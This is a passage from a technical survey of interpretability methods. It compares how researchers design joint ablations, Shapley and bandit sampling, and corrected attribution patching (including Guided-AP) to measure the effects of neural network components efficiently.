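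The advantage also depends on noise being independent between runs, which a researcher can usually avoid by reusing the same prompts. In the earlier example of paired runs, testing the same 50 prompts with and without the ablation reduced the variance from 0.36 to 0.005. With 50 new prompts in every run, the balanced plan would reduce it only to 0.09. If all eight runs use the same 50 prompts, the variance is 0.005 under both plans, because each prompt's own score cancels and the additive model then gives the effects exactly. Joint ablations would therefore have no advantage over well-paired single ones if effects added up, but effects often don't, which is the better reason to use joint ablations.

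### When one component can replace another

Suppose components A and B are redundant. The output is 1 if at least one of them is on, and it falls to 0 only if both are off. There are four possible runs, and the additive model has three unknowns: b and the two weights. Any three of the four runs give F the same determinant, 1/s⁶, so D-optimality treats all four choices as equally good. They lead to different conclusions, and all of them are wrong:

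| Run left out | Estimated loss without A | Estimated loss without B | Prediction for the missing run | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only A off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A researcher who leaves out the double ablation would conclude that neither component does anything. The other choices show that something in the pair matters. None of the choices reveals an error, because three unknowns always fit three scores perfectly. Fisher information can't show that the model lacks a term or that an arrow in a causal graph points the wrong way.

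Adding the missing interaction term between A and B to the model solves the problem. The model then has four unknowns, so every three-run design has a determinant of zero, and D-optimality requires all four runs, including the double ablation. The estimated interaction is 1, because removing both components degrades performance by 1 while removing either one alone has no effect.

But n components have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Seven components have 21, so a model with all pairwise interactions has 29 unknowns and needs at least 29 runs. Leaving the interactions out can make an efficient design misleading. Suppose components 1 and 2 in the eight-run plan are redundant and the other five do nothing. The score is 0 in runs 2 and 3 and 1 in the rest. The estimates give components 1 and 2 an effect of 0.5 each, which is reasonable. They also imply that removing component 4 raises the score by 0.5, although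 component 4 has no effect. In every run with component 4 on, components 1 and 2 are both on or both off, so the regression can't separate component 4 from their interaction.

Eight more runs, with every "on" and "off" in the first eight swapped, would correct the estimate for component 4 but would not distinguish all 21 interactions from each other. An image classifier with 22,720 components has about 258 million pairs, so no researcher can include them all.

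### COAR: predicting random joint ablations

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested how well the additive model works without interactions. For a given input, their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates many random sets of components, all of the same size, by setting their weights to zero. For each set, it records the score for the right answer minus the highest score for a wrong one. It then fits the additive model to these differences by linear regression.

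They tested how well the fitted weights predicted the outputs for new random sets. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs for sets of the same size as those used in the fit.

| Network | Components | Joint ablations | Share off in each run | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (small image classifier) | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (larger image classifier) | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
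| GPT-2 (language model) | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (language model) | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

The components are filters in the image classifiers, single weight vectors in GPT-2, and blocks of ten weight vectors in Phi-2. For ResNet-50, adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of only 0.34, which means it explains about 12 percent of the variance between sets. COAR explains about 42 percent.

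The single effects predict poorly because a filter's effect changes when about 1,100 others are missing. Noise can't explain that gap, since the single effects are exact on a fixed input. COAR estimates each filter's average effect under those conditions, and the test sets came from the same conditions, which favors COAR. A researcher who wants to know what a filter does in the intact network may still prefer the single ablation.

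The additive model became less accurate as more components were removed. For ResNet-18, weights fitted with 10 percent of filters off had a correlation of 0.70 when 12.5 percent were off and 0.68 when 15 percent were off. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.89 with 1 percent of components off and 0.83 with 5 percent off.

Small sets therefore have an advantage, but each run provides less information. If each run turns off a random share a of the components, the variance of an estimated weight is roughly s²/(N a(1 − a)) after N runs, when N is much larger than the number of components. On a fixed input, s² is the variance that the additive model leaves unexplained. If s² stays the same, reaching a given precision takes about five times as many runs at a share of 5 percent as at 50 percent. In practice s² would probably rise with the share, because larger sets bring in more interactions.

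COAR's data can't determine the overall level of the weights, only the differences between them, because every run turns off the same number of components. Adding the same amount to every weight and lowering b to match leaves all the predictions unchanged, so F has a determinant of zero. This doesn't affect the reported correlations, because each test also used sets of one size. Including some runs of the intact network would make it possible to determine the level.

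Even so, the weights were accurate enough to guide changes to a network. Shah and colleagues used them to find eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters that, when removed, cut the network's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent but left its overall accuracy about the same.

#### Attention heads that share the work

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied the same regression to ten models that answer questions about pictures. They asked each model to name the main object in an image, and ablated a head by replacing the image information it reads with an average.

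Single ablations showed little. In one model with 7 billion parameters, in 80 percent of cases, no head accounted for more than 5 percent of the change in output. In every model, the additive model fitted to joint ablations explained more than 77 percent of the variance on average. So the heads did affect the output, but the effect was spread across many of them.

A further test suggested that some of the heads were redundant. Starting with all the heads off, Kim and colleagues turned them on in order of estimated importance until the output reached 80 percent of its normal value. They then counted how many of the top heads they had to remove from the intact model to bring the output below 20 percent. They had to remove many more heads than they had turned on, and the difference grew with model size. A small set of heads was enough to do the task, but other heads could do much of it when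 that set was removed.

A researcher who already knows the main heads can look for such replacements directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main heads of a known circuit and then measures how much each remaining head's effect changes from its effect in the intact model. This change is an interaction. In the model tested, ranking heads by this change placed a true backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Ranking them by their effects after the removal alone gave 76 percent.

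#### Fitting interactions as well

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) included interactions in the regression. They studied three groups of 96 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each group from three neighboring layers. For each group, they ablated 5,000 random sets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Since every possible set was equally likely, about half of the 96 heads were ablated in a typical run.

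With all pairs included, a group of 96 heads has 4,657 unknowns, nearly as many as the runs. Butler and colleagues fitted a series of small decision trees to the results and extracted the strongest interactions from the trees, rather than estimating every unknown separately. Decision trees work well if a strong interaction usually comes with strong effects from its individual members. The researchers had found this pattern for words and image patches, where over 80 percent of the combinations formed by removing one member from a strong interaction were themselves strong.

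Redundant components have detectable individual effects when half of the network is missing. In the example with A and B, removing A alone from the intact network doesn't lower performance. But if B is off half the time, removing A lowers performance by 0.5 on average, so A's effect can be detected before testing for the interaction.

To test the results, Butler and colleagues used each fitted model to choose which heads to keep, then measured accuracy on the remaining 111 questions. Heads chosen based on interactions gave higher accuracy than those chosen with an additive model at every pruning level tested, in all three groups. They also gave higher accuracy than the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions within a layer became more important in the deeper layers.

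### How much a better design could add

All of these regressions used random sets. Shah and colleagues chose them for simplicity and note that choosing the sets more carefully might be more efficient. Butler and colleagues suggest choosing the sets adaptively in future work.

Choosing ablations at random is already nearly optimal when there are many more runs than unknowns. Suppose a researcher fits n weights by ordinary least squares to N random ablations. For large n and N, the variance of each weight is about 1/(1 − n/N) times the smallest possible value for the same share of components off, so even a perfect design could reduce the variance by at most a fraction n/N. By this rough calculation, the largest possible reduction is 2 percent for Butler and colleagues' 96 heads and 5,000 runs. For COAR it is 5 percent on ResNet-18, 23 percent on ResNet-50 and 32 percent on GPT-2.

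If a researcher wanted to estimate every pairwise interaction among the 96 heads from the same 5,000 runs, n/N would rise to 93 percent. A design that good may not exist, but there would be far more to gain from choosing the sets carefully. There is also more to gain when a researcher can do only a few more runs than there are components, as in the example with seven components and eight runs.

### Choosing pairs in a network with known structure

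One experiment compared an informed choice of joint ablations with a random one. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built small artificial networks of 24 components and gave each component a known role:

- Three were critical, so removing any one of them did serious damage.
- Six formed redundant pairs, where either member could do the work alone.
- Six formed synergistic pairs, which contributed only if both members were on.
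- Four formed pairs of a working component and an idle copy that could replace it.
- Five contributed little or nothing.

The learner, a set of boosted decision trees, was given no information about these roles. It received the results of all 24 single ablations and of a limited number of the 276 possible pairs, then predicted the damage from other pairs. Tomaszewski measured damage as the mean squared change in the network's output probability, divided by the variance of that probability in the intact network.

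With randomly chosen pairs, more ablations gave better predictions. Across 30 networks, the average error fell from 0.0335 with four pairs to 0.0148 with 56. The rank correlation between predicted and actual damage rose from 0.63 to 0.88.

The informed rule did no better than random choice. It gave every pair a score made up of four parts and ablated the highest-scoring pairs first:

| Part of the score | Weight |
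|---|---|
| Similarity of the two components' connections | 0.40 |
| Strength of the correlation between their activations | 0.25 |
| Sum of their separate effects | 0.20 |
| Random number | 0.15 |

The area under its error curve was on average 0.007 larger than for random choice, and it was often worse when there were few pairs. Tomaszewski suggests that preferring pairs that look informative can give the learner an unrepresentative sample, which makes its predictions worse for pairs in general.

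The rule also differs from an optimal design in ways that could explain the result. Expected information gain depends on what the learner is still uncertain about, but the rule includes no estimate of this. It ranks all the pairs in advance and never reorders them in response to results, so it can keep testing similar pairs after the learner can predict their effects. The third part of the score also gives redundant pairs a low priority, because a redundant component has a small effect on its own. The experiment is therefore evidence against this rule, not against choosing ablations by their information.

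Finding interactions also counted for little in the measure of success. In a separate experiment with 20 other networks, Tomaszewski compared the trees with a rule that added the two single effects. The rule had an average error of 0.004, against 0.027 for trees trained on single ablations and 56 pairs, because most pairs were nearly additive. Much of the trees' improvement with more pairs may therefore have come from learning to add. A regression with additive effects built in could use all the pair ablations to estimate interactions.

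On a small set of pairs with strong interactions, the simple rule's error rose to 0.054, and the trees now did better, at 0.028. But trees trained without any pair ablations did better still, at 0.021, so the pair data didn't clearly help even there.

The trees trained on pairs gave the interaction the right sign for 58 of 60 redundant pairs but only 11 of 60 synergistic pairs. The interaction should be negative for a synergistic pair, because removing either member already stops the pair's contribution. Removing the other does no further damage, so the sum of the single effects counts the same loss twice. Tomaszewski did not determine whether the learner, the choice of pairs or the measure of damage caused the errors.

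The measure may be part of the reason, because it squares the change in output probability. If two components each lower the probability by 0.1 and their effects add, the squared change is 0.01 for each alone and 0.04 for both together. This counts as a positive interaction of 0.02 before the division by the variance, although neither component affects what the other does. Recording the signed change in the output, as COAR does, is a better way to detect interactions.

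### Bandits and expected information gain

No published study seems to have used D-optimality or expected information gain to choose joint ablations of network components. The closest method in regular use is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly selects one of several uncertain options to sample next.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used one to find the most important filters in image classifiers. They defined importance by the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A component's Shapley value is the average drop in performance from removing it, taken over all possible orders of removing the components one by one. In the example with A and B, the loss always occurs when the second of the two is removed, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

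There are too many removal orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled them at random. They saved time by stopping each sequence once the network had stopped working, and saved more by using a bandit algorithm. After each round, the algorithm calculated a confidence interval for every filter and compared it with the 100th-largest estimate. If the whole interval lay above or below that value, the algorithm stopped measuring the filter, because the interval already indicated whether the filter belonged in the top 100.

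On a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988. On Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing 20 cut it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

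The bandit stops measuring a filter once it is clearly outside the top 100, even if its value is still very uncertain. A Fisher design using A-optimality would keep measuring that filter, because its variance counts as much as any other filter's. The bandit's approach makes more sense for a researcher who only wants a list of important components. But it chooses only which filters to keep measuring, and the random order determines which others are missing at the time, so it doesn't search for the most informative combination of ablations.

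Later work has reused the idea without closing this gap. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies the same selection rule to networks that learn one task after another. *AblateCell* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm to choose ablations in research software for modeling cells, but it ablates parts of the code rather than parts of a network.

*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (2025) applies D-optimality to a related problem, estimating how each input to a model affects the output. The method assumes that the response is nearly linear over small changes in the inputs and that the noise is the same everywhere. Its advantage over a standard method that needs less computation was clearest when the model's predictions were unreliable on unusual inputs, and modest otherwise. Turning a component off is a large change, so the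 assumption of local linearity would be harder to defend for ablations.

#### Choosing subsets by expected information gain

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct test. It uses expected information gain to select which sets to evaluate, and estimates Shapley values for any function of a set of "players", which could be input features, training examples or, in principle, attention heads.

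It starts with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every possible set and gives each prediction an uncertainty. Sets that differ in only a few players get similar predictions, and the model learns from the data how much each player's presence matters for that similarity. Let Σ be the current covariance of the outputs for all the sets, and Σ_S the covariance after evaluating the set S. Shapley values are weighted sums of the outputs, so a matrix A of known weights converts the outputs into Shapley values. The gain from evaluating S is

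½ [log det(AΣAᵀ) − log det(AΣ_S Aᵀ)]

This applies the linear Gaussian formula again, but to the quantities the researcher wants to know instead of to all the unknowns. The method also adapts to the results by refitting the similarity measure after every run.

The Gaussian process leaves some uncertainty about the double ablation even after the intact network and both single ablations have been run, so running the double ablation can still have a positive gain. In an additive model without noise, those three runs would already determine the result of the double ablation.

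Rundel and colleagues tested the method on problems with 8 to 101 players, including measuring the importance of input features, training data and training settings, and explaining image classifiers. It consistently gave more accurate estimates than the best existing methods when given few evaluations. They list no applications that ablate a network's components, although 96 attention heads would fall within the range of sizes they tested.

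Whether the method would save time there depends on how long each ablation takes. Rundel and colleagues designed it for evaluations that take a lot of compute, such as retraining a model. Butler and colleagues needed only about 1.7 seconds per ablation on one processor, and about two and a half hours for all 5,000. At that speed, the method saves time only if choosing which set to ablate next takes less time than running the ablations it avoids.

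## Guided attribution patching: spending a limited budget of exact measurements

Exact activation patching needs a separate model run for each component on each prompt. This is practical for the attention heads of a small network, but not for every neuron at every position in a text. *AtP*, by János Kramár and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the example of Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Patching every neuron at every position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs.

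Attribution patching gives a researcher a rough estimate for every component before they measure any of them exactly. The design problem is then to choose which estimates to check.

### What the estimates save

*Attribution Patching*, the post in which Nanda introduced the method, gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. The attribution estimates take about as much computation as four runs, or roughly 30,000 times less.

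*Query Circuits* (2025) timed exact patching and attribution patching on the connections between components in GPT-2 Large. For a single prompt, a program that tests each connection by exact patching took about five hours, while two versions of attribution patching took less than ten seconds.

Biologists who knock out genes have no equivalent of attribution patching, because they can't compute a gradient through a living cell. *A graph-based learning approach to predict the effects of gene perturbations* (Jin, Sverchkov and colleagues, 2026) describes large knock-out screens as expensive and labor-intensive. Its method predicts the effects of untested knock-outs, but it needs the results of other knock-outs first.

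Such predictions may also be poor. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models, and none beat the simple baselines. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang found that models of this kind also exaggerate effect sizes. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the matter as unsettled, since the larger models do better on the measures used in some recent benchmarks.

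### Checking the largest estimates first

The simplest way to use a limited budget is to rank the components by estimated effect and patch the top ones exactly, as Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend. This exposes overestimates, but it misses components whose estimates are far too small, because they rank too low to be patched.

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses. One is saturation, where the network's response is flat at the starting point. For example, tanh has a slope of about 0.01 at x = 3, so the linear estimate of the change from moving x to 0 is −0.03, but the actual change is −0.995. Attention weights saturate similarly when a head directs nearly all its attention to one position.

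The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by only 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. It also repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time, which disrupts accidental cancellations. In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching needed fewer runs to find the most important components than any alternative tested, and the two changes usually helped further. The alternatives included patching random sets of components together, much like the regressions on joint ablations.

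Random sets are still useful for finding out what the ranking missed. After selecting the top components, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the rest and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. Assuming that effects are roughly additive, they use this comparison to calculate an upper confidence limit on the largest effect still undetected.

### How far off the estimates can be

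The accuracy of attribution patching depends largely on the size of the change. Nanda found it a good approximation for the outputs of individual attention heads in GPT-2 small, but a bad one for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports the same dependence for features. Small changes to a feature had almost exactly the predicted effect. When the change was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, it was off by more than half in most cases.

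*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a worse failure in a small transformer trained from five random starting points. The estimated effects of mean ablation correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of the five networks, and the best correlation was 0.585. The researchers think the gradient predicts the effect of a large change poorly because it is small and noisy once training has converged. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, fast approximations produced circuits that did not account well for the model's behavior, and the researchers went back to exact patching.

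### Correcting for curvature

*When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, examines the error with a Taylor expansion, as in the pruning methods but for a change in an activation. If Δ is the exact effect of changing the activation by δ and Δ̂ is the linear estimate, then

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the activation, and Φ(δ) is the remainder. If H changes along the path at a rate of at most L, the remainder is no larger than L‖δ‖³/6. The quadratic term should therefore account for most of the error when the change in activation is moderate.

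In the example from the introduction, the score rises by 0.5 per unit of activation and the patch moves the activation by 2, so the estimated effect is 1. If the second derivative is −0.4, the quadratic term is ½ × (−0.4) × 2² = −0.8, and the corrected estimate is 0.2.

Zhang and Wang turn the same term into a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

In the example, R is 0.8. A score near 0 means that curvature hardly changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate.

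Neither calculation needs the whole matrix H. The researcher computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result to get the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Another dot product with δ gives the quadratic term. This takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

Most of the relevant curvature arises as a component's output passes through the rest of the network, not from the component's local curvature, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature gave errors above 750 percent, far worse than no correction.

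The table shows how well the whole-network correction worked. Each figure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the change into five parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature for each. Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient at points along the path. In the Greater-Than task, the model must give a year later than one in the prompt.

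| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
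| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

On the indirect-object task, the correction usually removed most of the error. The exception was Pythia-410M, where the change in activation was so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Taking five steps fixed this.

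On factual completion, a large error remained in every model. Smooth curvature probably doesn't explain all of it, because integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, yet the error on Gemma-2-2B was still about 41 percent with ten points.

Attention head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small detects repeated names and ranks seventh of 144 heads, with an exact effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head to 12th, within the top 20. Its reliability score was 1.32.

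#### Whether the correction is worth its cost

Zhang and Wang left integrated gradients out of the tests on models with 8 billion parameters or more because each task would have taken about 25 GPU-days. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head require 10,240 forward and backward passes for every prompt. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task.

But exact patching of the same heads takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. A forward and a backward pass together take about three times as long as a forward pass, so exact patching should need about a thirtieth as much computation as integrated gradients, or less than one GPU-day per task. Integrated gradients is therefore a weak baseline for anyone who wants the effects of individual heads.

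The Hessian correction has a similar problem. In a later timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because the measurements ran in batches and the products ran one at a time. At that rate, measuring a single component exactly is faster than correcting its estimate. The correction saves time only if one product is used for many components, but when it corrects them all together, each component's term also includes its interactions with the others.

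The reliability score is a useful warning, but it gives many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that bad. Most of the difficulty came from components that the patch barely changed. Without the quarter of components with the smallest changes, the score separated reliable from unreliable estimates almost perfectly.

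Zhang and Wang propose computing the score first and correcting only the components it flags. But the score already contains the quadratic term, so anyone who has computed it can apply the one-step correction to every component with no extra computation. It makes more sense to use the score to choose which components get a more compute-intensive method, such as a five-step correction or an exact measurement.

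### Guided-AP on a single prompt

A few months later, the same two researchers and Minxing Zheng took a different approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). Their method, Guided-AP, measures some components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest, rather than deriving the error from the network's curvature.

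This can work only if different components have similar errors, which they often do on a single prompt. In about half of the cases tested on Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign.

The main experiments estimated the effects of all the neurons in a layer, of which Gemma-2-9B has 14,336, with a budget of 256 exact measurements. Guided-AP proceeds as follows:

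1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Measure these 64 neurons exactly. This is the pilot sample.
4. Subtract each pilot neuron's estimate from its measured effect, and take the median of the 64 differences.
5. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
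6. Report the exact effect for the 256 measured neurons. For all the others, report the estimate plus the median.

The median is a better correction than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five pilot errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, their mean is 0.204 but their median is 0.03. Adding 0.204 to every estimate would make most of them worse, whereas adding 0.03 would improve them. The median gave lower error than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

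A pilot also has a price, since those 64 measurements can't go to the neurons with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total reduction in error, compared with spending everything on the largest estimates, equals

H − E − C

where H is the reduction from the best possible shift of the unmeasured estimates, E is what the researcher loses because the pilot only approximates that shift, and C is the error that the displaced measurements would have removed. On Gemma-2-9B the pilot median achieved 96 to 97 percent of the benefit of the best shift, and C was small.

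#### Results at equal runtime

The baseline uses the same computing time to measure exactly the effects with the largest estimates, and leaves the other estimates uncorrected. The table shows how much lower the average error was with Guided-AP.

| Model | Indirect objects | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
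| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The Gemma results come from 100 prompts per task, while those for the 32-billion-parameter model come from 10, 31 and 40. The gains depend somewhat on numerical precision. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against a more precise calculation of the output, every gain shrank but remained positive, in one case falling from 10.9 to 4.1 percent.

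The pilot neurons needed to be chosen at random. As a control, the researchers measured the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and used their median error as the correction. This avoids separate pilot measurements, but it raised the error in eight of the nine combinations. The table gives the three Gemma results, relative to checking the largest estimates without a correction.

| Task | Largest estimates, no correction | Largest estimates, reused for the correction | Guided-AP |
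|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual completion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Neurons with large estimated effects have unusual errors, so their median error is a bad correction for the thousands of ordinary neurons. Tomaszewski suspected a similar problem with pairs of components chosen because they looked informative. The division into eight groups mattered much less, and on Gemma-2-9B a plain random sample did about as well.

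#### How much the gain matters

The improvement is large in relative terms, but attribution patching was already accurate for these neurons. The next table compares the methods on 30 prompts from the indirect-object task. Error is the sum of the errors in a layer as a percentage of the sum of the true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
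| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step Hessian correction of the 256 largest | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step Hessian correction of the 256 largest | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with five Hessian steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly. None of the methods that correct only the largest estimates reduced the error much below 1.3 percent, because most of the error comes from the thousands of neurons they don't correct. Guided-AP does better because it also corrects the estimates for those neurons.

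Guided-AP offers little benefit to a researcher who only wants to know which neurons matter most, because both it and the baseline found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. If two minutes per layer is acceptable, exact patching gives the effects without error. Guided-AP is most useful when a researcher needs every neuron's effect for many prompts or a larger model.

The savings also depend on the accuracy the researcher wants. On Gemma-2-9B's indirect-object task, checking the largest estimates took 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the average error down to 1 percent, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, checking the largest estimates reached 1 percent with 32 measurements, in a third of the time Guided-AP took. On factual completion, Guided-AP reached only 1.2 percent.

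### Learning from earlier prompts

The pilot has to be repeated for every prompt. If a component's error is similar across prompts of the same task, a researcher could measure the errors carefully on some prompts at the start and reuse the results on later ones. In a small example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error on new prompts, and the errors on earlier prompts predicted well which four.

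To correct an estimate, the researcher needs to know the sign and size of its error, but to choose what to measure, they need only the size of the error that remains after correction. Suppose head A's estimate is always 0.5 too low. Adding 0.5 fixes it on every future prompt, so there is no reason to measure the head again. Head B's estimate is 0.5 too low on half of the prompts and 0.5 too high on the other half. No fixed correction helps, but each exact measurement of B removes an error of 0.5.

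Zhang and colleagues prove that if the predicted size of every remaining error is within ε of its true expected value, then measuring the B components with the highest predictions leaves at most 2Bε more expected error than the best choice of B components.

#### Choosing what to measure

They tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts and fitted a model that predicts the size of the error in a head's estimated effect from the head's identity and the current estimate. On new prompts, they measured the heads with the largest predicted errors. The baseline again measured the heads with the largest estimated effects, with extra measurements to make up for those used in calibration. The table shows results projected from 100 test prompts to an analysis of 10,000.

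| Model and task | Error with 16 measurements per prompt | Error with 128 measurements per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, indirect objects | 12% lower | 7% lower |
| Qwen3-8B, factual completion | 20% higher | 2% lower |
| Qwen3-8B, subject–verb agreement | 3% lower | 4% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect objects | 29% higher | 12% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual completion | 18% higher | 2% higher |
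| Qwen2.5-7B, subject–verb agreement | 2% lower | 3% lower |

With 16 measurements per prompt, learned selection did clearly worse than the simple ranking in three of the six cases and clearly better in only one. On factual completion, the heads with the largest estimates also had the largest errors, so the simple ranking already picked the right heads and calibration was wasted.

The case for the simple ranking is even stronger in shorter analyses. At 100 prompts, it was the better choice in every setting. At 1,000 prompts, it was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, which included other versions of the learned rule, and no learned rule was significantly better in any. In settings where learning did help with 16 measurements per prompt, the projected break-even point was between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts. Many circuit studies use far fewer; the indirect-object experiments in *When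 Attribution Patching Lies*, for example, used between 50 and 280.

A lower average error also doesn't guarantee a better list of important heads. In one setting, a learned rule cut the error by 11 percent, but the share of the ten most important heads it found fell from 99.2 to 97.0 percent.

The researchers also tried learning the errors from curvature instead of exact measurements. They moved all the heads at once in random directions and computed one Hessian-vector product for each combination, so that the interactions between heads averaged out over many trials. With 128 measurements per prompt, this lowered the error on factual completion by 31 and 35 percent, whereas learning from exact measurements had barely lowered it. With 16 measurements, it did worse than the simple ranking on that task, as learning from exact measurements had, and it raised the error on Qwen2.5-7B's indirect-object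 task by 39 percent.

#### Correcting average effects

Researchers often care more about a component's average effect over a whole task than about its effect on individual prompts. To estimate this average, Guided-AP adds the average error from the calibration prompts to the average estimate and makes no exact measurements on the new prompts.

This worked very well for factual completion, reducing the error of the averages by 75 percent on one model and 79 percent on the other. The calibration data covered only 13 to 18 percent of the heads, so a small share of the heads must have caused most of the error. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error. Guided patching does better because the gradient already estimates most of the effect for every head, so the measurements are only needed to correct its errors.

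But on the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52 percent. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because the calibration measured a head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and the estimate's errors may be different on other prompts. For subject–verb agreement, they found no clear gain on either model.

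### Comparison with Fisher-information design

In both Guided-AP and Fisher-information design, a measurement is useful for what it implies about unmeasured quantities, but the two methods treat different quantities as unknown. Guided-AP treats the errors of attribution patching's linear model as the unknowns. If that model were correct, the gradient would already determine every effect, and exact measurements would add no information.

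A simple version of the problem fits the linear Gaussian theory. Suppose the error of component i is

eᵢ = m + rᵢ

where m is an offset that all components share and rᵢ is an independent deviation with variance ρ². An exact measurement on one prompt has no noise, which made the Fisher formula break down when the unknown was the component's own effect. For the shared offset m, however, the deviations rᵢ act as noise, and n measurements provide a Fisher information of n/ρ².

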